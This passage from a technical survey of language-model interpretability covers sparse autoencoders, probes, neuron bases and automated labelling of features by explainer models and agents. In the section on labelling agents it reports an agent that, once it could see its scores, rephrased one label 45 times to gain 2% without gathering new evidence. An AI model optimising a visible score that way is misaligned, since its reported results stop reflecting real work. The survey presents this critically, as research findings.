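
The invented properties occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, but the ranking was the same on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated properties. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true direction and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the others. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, though, because on real activations the partly random versions of TopK came about as close to the trained version as those of the other kinds did to theirs.

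### Random directions on real activations

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped dictionaries and compared them with fully trained ones:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns when each feature fires.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the feature directions.
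- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. The two middle columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use only the best feature or the best five, on tasks such as sentiment and news topic. Causal editing tests whether swapping the features of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

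| Dictionary | Explained variance | Best feature | Best five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen features also scored almost as well as labels for trained features (0.87 against 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5).

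No single baseline matches the trained dictionaries on every measure. The paper's main claim is that the baselines match them on labels (0.87 against 0.90), single-feature classifiers (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The frozen decoder is much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder is noticeably worse in the classifiers.

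The significance tests also favour training somewhat more than the headline does. In 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained dictionaries were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at single-feature classification in 21 and at editing in 20. Each dictionary had only three runs, so failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

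Some of the editing comparisons barely distinguish between the dictionaries. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, every dictionary, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

### Uninformative scores and meaningless features

Korznikov and colleagues conclude from this only that the usual scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has found the model's own directions, not that features are meaningless. They say explicitly that they are not passing a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The design of their baselines supports this narrower conclusion.

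A dictionary with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which alone determines when a feature fires. Labels and single-feature classifiers depend only on when the feature fires. A feature could fire on exactly the French texts, making the label "text in French" correct, even though the feature's direction is random. The random direction is a serious problem for anyone who wants to steer with it, but the label still describes a real pattern. Scores fall when the encoder is random instead, and only about 30% of those features had labels that scored above 0.7.

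The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting value can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to a given random one. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen feature starting within 0.8 of a given property's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but an overlap of 0.6 may be enough for many purposes. Still, results remained strong when they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which keeps directions close to their starting values and allows an overlap of only about 0.31. Editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-feature accuracy from 0.66 to 0.64.

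In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights and found that, in many settings, the usual quality measures and automated label scores were similar to those from trained models. A random network's activations still depend on the input words, so a feature that fires on the word "however" can get an accurate label in either network. The label score measures whether a description fits the firing pattern, not whether the model learned that pattern or uses it.

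Earlier evidence looked better for dictionaries. In *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, learned features had better label scores than random directions or neurons, even without the learned offset that sets weak activations to zero. This doesn't contradict the newer results, because those random directions had no trained encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of dictionary train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds and report the gap on each measure. When time is short, the frozen encoder is probably the most useful baseline for claims about labels, and the frozen decoder for claims about steering.

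### A few features or the whole activation

Someone who already knows which property to detect can use a dictionary in place of the raw activation. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the dictionary's encoder on the activations of the training examples.
2. For each feature, subtract its average strength on the negatives from its average strength on the positives.
3. Keep the k features with the largest differences in either direction.
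4. Fit a logistic regression on the strengths of those k features, usually with an L1 penalty so that many of the weights become zero.

The second step favours features with large strengths. A feature that averages 30 on French and 24 on English has a difference of 6, so it ranks above one that averages 2 on French and is always 0 on English, even though the lower-ranked feature may separate the languages much better. This matters less when k is 128 than when it is 1.

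In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used public dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. With so many dictionaries and values of k to try, one was bound to do well on each task by luck. To guard against this, they simulated a researcher who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with dictionary classifiers among the options and once without. They compared the two choices on test data.

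With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher picked a dictionary classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly. This was not very surprising, because a dictionary has little to add when a probe has enough training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to do better when data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled, because restricting the classifier to a few meaningful features might prevent overfitting. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped the classes of up to half the examples. Dictionaries gave no meaningful average improvement in any setting.

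Dictionary classifiers also often did worse than plain logistic regression on eight tasks with changed test text. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature fired less on the phrase in all 15 other languages they checked, and not at all in French, because it detected the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

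Pooling across tokens can make dictionaries look better than they are. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that dictionary classifiers using each feature's maximum over all tokens slightly beat probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method on 60 of their tasks, dictionary classifiers beat last-token probes on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% when both read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once they added an attention probe, which also reads every token, so most of the apparent benefit came from reading more tokens.

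Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar findings in a March 2025 progress update by Lewis Smith and colleagues. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Plain probes were almost perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. Classifiers that used a few dictionary features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt.

One likely reason is that a probe can use everything in the activation, whereas a dictionary classifier can use only what the encoder kept. A dictionary is also at a disadvantage because it has to cover all properties at once, while a probe needs to find only one. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect dictionary might give a classifier only a mild advantage, so their results are not strong evidence that the features are wrong. The results are good evidence for using a plain probe by default when examples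 of the property are available.

### Choosing features to change

A feature that differs strongly between the classes is a sensible input for a classifier, but it may be a bad choice for steering or ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A statistical test of importance ranked one feature first for this task and another 23rd. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this was a much smaller change to the activation. (They chose this example after the main analysis, to illustrate it.)

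The cause is the same as in Jiang's example, where a model stores a property twice but reads only one of the copies. The two copies always vary together in natural text, so no amount of it can show which one the model uses. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the average edit moves activations in a direction in which natural activations do not vary, statistics computed from natural activations and outputs do not constrain the edit's effect at all, unless something else restricts how the model might respond.

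The remedy is to use the model's gradient, ∇F(x), which gives the rate at which the output F changes with each entry of the activation x. If an intervention would add Δ(x) to the activation, its predicted effect is the average of

Δ(x)·∇F(x)

over the prompts. One backward pass per prompt is enough to calculate it.

Guo and colleagues ablated single features from dictionaries for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Among the ablations that changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe scored low partly because of the experiment's design. It read only the last token, where many of the features never fired, so it predicted no change for them, which counted as a miss.

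Sets of up to ten features chosen by the gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight, for every combination of model and task. In most cases, they also had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference in class averages. But a large effect is not always the desired one. The gradient's prediction is also accurate only for moderate edits. When the researchers raised a feature to five times its highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half for most features.

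### New combinations of known properties

Probes and dictionaries can both fail on a text whose properties they have seen before but never together. Suppose a model stores three properties in two dimensions:

- French adds (0.6, 0.8).
- Wine adds (1, 0).
- Poetry adds (−0.6, 0.8).

All the training texts are about wine, and each is either French prose or an English poem. The French texts have the activation (1.6, 0.8) and the English ones (0.4, 0.8), so a difference-of-means probe classifies a text as French if the first entry is above 1. A French poem that is not about wine has the activation (0, 1.6), so the probe classifies it as not French.

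Sparse coding gets this case right if it has the three directions. For each new activation x, it searches for the strengths f that minimise

½‖x − Df‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where the columns of D are the directions. It can rebuild (0, 1.6) from French and poetry at strength 1 each, a total of 2, or from wine at 1.2 and poetry at 2, a total of 3.2. The penalty favours the smaller total, so sparse coding correctly finds French and poetry. It never needed an example of the two together.

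A sparse autoencoder minimises a similar loss, but over its whole training set. Its encoder estimates the strengths in a single pass, using weights fitted to the combinations of properties in that data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on artificial activations with between 50 and 10,000 properties, holding back some combinations for the test. When given the true directions, sparse coding identified the target property in new combinations with about 97% accuracy for every number of properties tested.

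Learning the directions is the harder problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried a classical method that alternates between estimating the strengths and improving the directions. With up to 500 properties, it reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With more properties, it was less accurate than the probe. At 5,000 properties, its learned directions had a similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size. Replacing their encoders with sparse coding did not help either, because the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions.

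The advice in the paper's title is therefore premature for large models, whose true directions nobody knows. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8% on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder. These tasks did not test new combinations, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations. The results show that the classical method can run with about 16,000 features, but they give little reason to switch to it.

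In the same study's experiments, sparse coding began to work at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, where m is the number of properties and k is the number active. For 3,200 properties with 20 active, that is about 200 dimensions, twice as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. Their test on invented data, where recovery was poor, was therefore unusually hard. Even so, TopK's near-perfect recovery shows that a dictionary could learn equally common directions in that setting.

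### Neurons

Dictionaries became popular because single neurons, the individual entries inside an MLP layer, seemed impossible to interpret. But neurons require no training, don't depend on a random seed and leave no reconstruction error. Several recent studies argue that researchers gave up on them too early.

One reason may be that earlier comparisons often used the wrong entries, taking them from the output of the MLP layer, where the final weights have already mixed the neurons together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they use neurons to trace circuits.

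*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two.) About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says these preliminary estimates depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. They are still far higher than the figure from the earlier OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, where about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

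In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. They kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations on each token and set the rest to zero in every layer at once, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using the Gemma Scope dictionary with 80 active features at a single layer raised Gemma-2-2B's loss by nearly 4%. The comparison is rough because the models and recording points differ.

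Other models appear to be less sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. Although the share fell with size, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so an analyst explaining one token in a large model has more neurons to examine.

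Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This result is less impressive given that labels for soft-frozen features scored 0.87 on a similar test. The study does include random directions as a baseline in its analysis of what neurons do in circuits. In its most convincing test of the descriptions, a model used them to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague or mistaken.

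Neurons exist only inside MLP layers, so someone who wants to know what the residual stream holds at a given point, including information that attention has moved there, still needs a probe or a dictionary.

### Properties nobody specified

The best argument for a dictionary is that it can reveal a property nobody thought to look for. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to distinguish human text from ChatGPT's. A single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. When they examined the data, they found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about how AI writes.

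They then showed that a probe could have revealed the same flaw. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Still, a probe combines everything it responds to into one score, while a dictionary lists features separately, often with labels that someone else has already made.

Another feature fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, marks as correct. A vote among three language models suggested that CoLA misclassifies about a quarter of its sentences. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than a probe trained on CoLA's original classifications did. This makes sense because the dictionary learned the feature without seeing those classifications.

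Dictionaries can also be used to build classifiers whose decisions people can trace to labelled features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, starts with public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, trains them further on texts from the detection task and discards every feature whose label predicts its behaviour poorly. It then fits a logistic regression on the remaining features. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on text like the training data and on a test set from other sources.

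| Detector | Similar text | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Counts of grammar and style | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| Readable features of the original Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Readable features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 |

The readable classifier on the original model clearly does best on new text, but the dictionary may contribute little to that advantage. Readable features of the fine-tuned model did no better on new text than the fine-tuned model itself, which suggests that the advantage comes from using the original model's activations. The main comparison also doesn't include a plain probe on those activations, and such a probe might have done just as well.

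The readability is easier to credit to the dictionary. On a dataset of academic peer reviews, every trained detector was almost perfect, and the feature labels showed why. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, fired in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. The researchers also checked whether the labels described the real reasons for a decision. They gave another model the list of active features and asked it to rewrite AI texts without them, changing less than 30% of the tokens. After three rounds, 60–100% of the texts passed as human, compared with at most 8.7% after a plain request to make the text sound more human. (The rewriting model exceeded its limit, but still edited less than 40% of the tokens.)

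An auditor can use such a list to decide that bold headings are an unfair reason to accuse a student, and remove that feature. A probe offers no comparable way to remove one reason and keep the others. But if a property is already defined and has examples, it takes less work to fit a probe and consult a public dictionary only if the probe's behaviour needs explaining.

### How two large teams have shifted

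Google DeepMind's team came to much the same view. In its March 2025 update, it said it would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but keep them as one of its tools. It still released Gemma Scope 2 that December, and several of its researchers worked on the AI-text detector. But Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

Anthropic's researchers did much to popularise dictionaries, with *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023 and a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Some of the company's newer work returns to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steer models about as well as trained methods. The work came partly from Anthropic's fellows programme, so it shows renewed interest in neurons rather than a company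 decision to drop dictionaries.

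## Writing labels with a language model

The features in a new dictionary are numbered but not labeled. At ten minutes per feature, a person would need about 2,700 hours to label a dictionary of 16,384 features. Researchers therefore use an explainer model to write the labels.

### The standard procedure

Suppose that feature 4021 of some dictionary fires on wine, and nobody knows this yet. The usual way to label it follows a pipeline that the research group EleutherAI released in July 2024. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a later version. With contrasts added, the procedure has six steps:

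1. Run the model and the dictionary's encoder over a broad collection of text, and save the passages where the feature fires, with its strength on each token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. Sort the passages by the feature's highest strength in each, divide them into ten equal groups, and take four from each group. Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens.
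3. Mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and give their strengths after each passage.
4. Add some passages on which the feature does not fire, preferably near misses.
5. Ask the explainer for one short description that fits the marked tokens and excludes the contrasts.
6. Store the label with the dictionary's version, the feature's number, the text collection, the sampling rule, the passages shown, the prompt and the explainer's exact version.

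A few of the passages for feature 4021 might look like this, with bold for the marks:

| Strength | Passage |
|---|---|
| 29 | a fine **Bordeaux** from the 1982 vintage |
| 27 | two glasses of red **Bordeaux** with the lamb |
| 14 | the **Riesling** was too sweet for him |
| 8 | grapes from the lower **vineyard** |
| 3 | she pulled the **cork** and poured |
| 0 | the morning flight to Bordeaux |
| 0 | a pint of dark beer |

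An explainer given only the top two passages will probably write "the word Bordeaux". The next three rule out that label and suggest "wine, including grapes, vineyards and bottles". The passage about the flight shows that the place name is not enough, and the one about beer shows that "alcoholic drinks" would be too broad.

In OpenAI's 2023 project, the explainer received one token per line, each followed by a number. EleutherAI later put delimiters around the active tokens within the passage instead, which keeps the passage readable.

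The contrasts are less standard. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only passages that activate the feature. EleutherAI proposed finding near misses by looking at where features with similar directions fire, mainly for testing labels. Near misses seem worth including when writing labels too, because without negative examples the explainer has no evidence of where the pattern stops.

Recording the settings matters because a label depends on them. Different explainer models often produce different descriptions of the same feature, and a label made from 40 examples across the activation range is not comparable with one made from the ten examples with the highest activations.

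### The strongest examples give narrow labels

EleutherAI tested several ways of choosing the examples used to label GPT-2 features. Labels written from only the most strongly activating examples scored worse than labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths. Part of the difference arises because the scoring passages also came from the whole range, but a label should cover that range.

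Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples tend to produce concise labels that fit only those examples, while sampling evenly across activation strengths can produce labels too broad to mean much. For feature 4021, an explainer given enough examples about corks, cheeses and dinner tables might write "food and drink".

Weak activations are also far more common than strong ones. In a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that weak activations make up over 98% of the total for the features they studied, and describe them as much noisier. At that rate, forty passages drawn at random would include less than one strong example on average. A mixture, such as twenty passages from the top 200 and twenty from the full range, is a reasonable compromise, and EleutherAI tried this among other options.

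EleutherAI tried asking the explainer for step-by-step reasoning, giving it the activation strengths, and listing the output tokens that the feature promotes. None of these improved scores significantly, and asking for reasoning made the labels vaguer because the model focused on irrelevant details. The explainer was Llama-3 70B, so the result may not hold for current models.

Some features get no label because the text collection never activates them. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma-2-9B in passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for the model never fired. The share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and to 1% with short passages from a collection closer to the training data. Trying other text is therefore worthwhile before calling such a feature dead.

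A simple test can also identify features that don't need the explainer. If a feature fires on only a few distinct tokens, EleutherAI places each one among 19 random tokens. If the feature still fires, it responds to the token itself regardless of context, and the token can serve as the label.

How often does one pass go wrong? Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma-2-2B dictionary, written with Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library. They judged 19 to be failures:

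- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output.
- Two were factually wrong. One described "short substrings", but the feature fired on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word label for a pattern that a person described in 14 words.

Two people made these judgements, looking at one layer and using fairly demanding criteria. Still, the seven output features show a problem that better sampling can't solve.

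### Labels based on effects

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires in contexts where such words are likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common. To describe these contexts, an explainer would have to work out what the model computed from the text. The label "promotes words about reputation" is much easier to write and more useful to someone who wants to steer with the feature.

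Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of getting such labels. The cheaper one, vocabulary projection, uses the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model applies to its final activation to get a score for every possible next token. Applying the same matrix to a feature's direction d gives

w = W_U · LayerNorm(d),

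where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model performs just before this step. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. If we ignore the rescaling and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a token whose row in W_U is (1, 1) gets 1.4, and a token whose row is (1, −0.5) gets 0.2. The explainer receives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a label from them.

This method takes one matrix multiplication but leaves out the effects of later layers. The other method, token change, includes those effects. The researchers fix the feature at a high strength while the model reads 32 random passages, then give the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

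They compared vocabulary projection and token change with ordinary labels, which are written from activating text, on dictionary features and neurons from four models. To test a label against the output, they steered the model with the feature and with two random features, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of text fitted the label. For residual-stream dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose the right set 49% of the time with ordinary labels, 57% with vocabulary projection and 55% with token change, compared with 33% for guessing. Ordinary labels were better at predicting which inputs activate a feature. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they passed that test for 86% of neurons, compared with 71% and 74% for the other two methods.

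On Gemma-2, labels based on both a feature's inputs and its outputs beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests. For example, one feature fired mostly on text about business and competition, and it promoted words about war. Neither fact alone gives a good label, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Joining the separate labels end to end, or giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once, worked better than having a model summarise the labels.

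In January 2026, Liu and Deng's *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* went further and used only weights. It also projects a feature's encoder weights onto the model's input embeddings to show which tokens would activate the feature. This gives each feature two token lists, one for its input and one for its output, without requiring any text or an explainer model.

Many features have no clear list of tokens. Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24% of features per layer met this standard in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early-layer features passed on the output side, so output lists are poorly suited to labeling them, but over half passed in the last layer. On the input side, a high share passed in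 early layers and almost none after the first third of the model.

Liu and Deng then switched off features that had passed and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The change was larger than for a comparable failed feature in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. It was typically 0.8 to 7.1 for features that had passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for those that had failed, so the lists do predict effects on the output.

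The 24–26% figure is less informative than it looks because it depends on the cut-offs, each of which is the median at one chosen layer. Features for variants of one word, such as "cold", "coldest" and "Cold", are also more likely to pass the spelling test than features for a broad topic. A feature for sarcasm would almost certainly fail. Weight-based lists are a good first step for features tied to particular words, and they can help identify which features need an output label, but they can't replace examples for other features.

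### Agents that test their own labels

An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, can test its labels, which an explainer working in one pass cannot do. It can write new text, run it through the model being studied and check whether the feature fires. For feature 4021, it might propose the label "the word Bordeaux", try the text "the Bordeaux airport was closed", get a strength of zero and revise the label.

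Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *SAGE*, that starts from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four labels. For each label, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, then reads how strongly it did. The system accepts the label, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another text. It then combines the accepted labels, so the final label can cover two unrelated uses of a feature.

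One feature in Qwen3-4B had the published label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested the feature on "won't" and "don't", found no activation on either, and narrowed the label to "can't". A Gemma feature for locks in multithreaded code did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door", which showed that its label should exclude door locks.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on ten features from each of four layers in three models, with GPT-5 writing the labels in both. Averaged over the twelve layers, new text written from the labels activated the feature at a rate of 0.59 with SAGE and 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method. Accuracy at predicting activations on held-out text was 0.71 with SAGE and 0.64 with Neuronpedia's method. The second result is probably a better guide to the quality of the labels, because the first test closely resembles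 SAGE's own procedure of writing text and checking whether the feature fires. SAGE needs about ten model calls per feature even if every label passes its first test.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar system, *InterpAgent*. For each candidate label, InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, checks where the best ones are weakest, and revises up to four times. If two different labels do equally well, it reports both.

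A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are little evidence that revising helps, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando treat them as a consistent improvement. Each original label was compared with four revisions, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five labels were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than the revision from any single round.

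The individual cases are more convincing. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature's examples were in informal French, which the original label didn't mention.

The extra testing is cheap in absolute terms. With GPT-4o mini, a one-pass label used one call and 727 tokens and cost $0.0002, while *InterpAgent* used 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens and cost $0.0061. The paper projects a cost of $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4. However, the same projection method estimates only a third of the measured cost for GPT-4o mini, so the actual cost for a large model could be several times higher.

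Parkhamchuk and Payne built their agent to fix the failures they had found. It could sample passages at any activation strength, write adversarial tests, look up the tokens a feature promotes and steer the model. On 27 features, its labels scored 81.6% on average, against 83.8% for one-pass Delphi labels. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Letting the agent see its scores caused part of the trouble. In one run it tested four theories, then rephrased its label 45 times to gain 2% without gathering more evidence. It rarely used steering, because labels about outputs get no points on tests about inputs. In long runs it also lost track of early findings until the researchers gave it a way to save notes.

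Interpretability researchers who labelled the same features by hand averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, the researcher's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% on one test, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that careful labels score too low, and that many features have no simple description. If they are right, the agent's labels could be better than its scores indicate. In targeted runs on features where Delphi had failed, the agent found patterns that Delphi had missed, such as television-related nouns for a feature that Delphi had labelled as being about the word "on".

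### What labelling costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from scoring the labels. To score a label on five examples, the older simulation method needed about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while the newer methods needed about 780 prompt tokens and 12 output tokens.

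The cost of writing a label in one pass is now negligible. Paulo and colleagues estimated it at $200 per million features with Llama 3.1 70B. Since then, spending has shifted to testing labels, which has raised the cost per feature again.

| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 (2024) | $0.0009 | $14 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | $0.0057 | $93 |
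| Paulo and colleagues, one pass | $0.0002 | $3 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, agent with GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $100 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne, agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39–1.70 | $6,400–27,900 |

(The 2024 figures appear to include scoring, and Paulo and colleagues' figure covers only writing.)

The two agents differ so much partly because Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens in its long runs. Because the gains are so uncertain, it makes sense to label the whole dictionary in one pass and use an agent only for features that a conclusion depends on. Labeling fifty such features with an agent would cost at most $85.

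### From a direction straight to a label

Methods that label a feature using the text that activates it must be rerun for each new dictionary. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to label a feature from its direction alone.

The model reads a fixed prompt asking for an explanation. At one layer, the researchers add the feature's direction to the activations of several prompt tokens:

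h′ = h + α n d,

where d is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of those activations, and α sets the strength, usually 0.2. Training adjusts only the layers after this point, so that the model's output matches an existing label for the feature. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, and another model had filtered out those that fitted their examples poorly.

The best version used Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 training labels. A judge assessed whether its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. On features the model had not seen, they agreed for 52% of those that met the training standard and 56% of a stricter selection. Agreement was 80.5% on 200 features from the start of the dictionary, where its training method places more general ones. Without training, the same model's agreement was 1–3%. With only 1,500 training labels, agreement was 36%, 41% and 74% on the three sets,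 respectively.

Smaller models did much worse. The best 1-billion-parameter version agreed on less than a fifth of the features that met the training standard. Agreement was also lower at later layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, perhaps because fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words.

Meng and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that their method avoids superficial explanations based on what the examples have in common. The model learns from such explanations, and it scores higher on the test when it reproduces them. If Neuronpedia's labels are too narrow, the trained model will probably learn to write narrow labels too. The filtering also means that the results provide little evidence about features without a clear pattern.

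The trained model appears to do more than copy. For a feature that always fired most strongly on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever". When the researchers added the directions for river names and for overflowing together, it wrote "river overflow". These are selected examples, but they suggest the method could produce first drafts of labels with little effort for a new dictionary on the same model and layer.

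### From an activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation in ordinary English without using a feature dictionary, and their training needs no existing labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

The system has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training goes as follows:

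1. Take an activation h from a middle or late layer and scale it to length 1.
2. Put h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token's embedding, and sample several descriptions.
3. Have the reconstructor produce an activation ĥ from each description alone.
4. Make the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions with a low error ‖h − ĥ‖², and less likely to write the others.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

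If four descriptions of one activation have errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the error has no gradient with respect to the discrete words in a description. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression.

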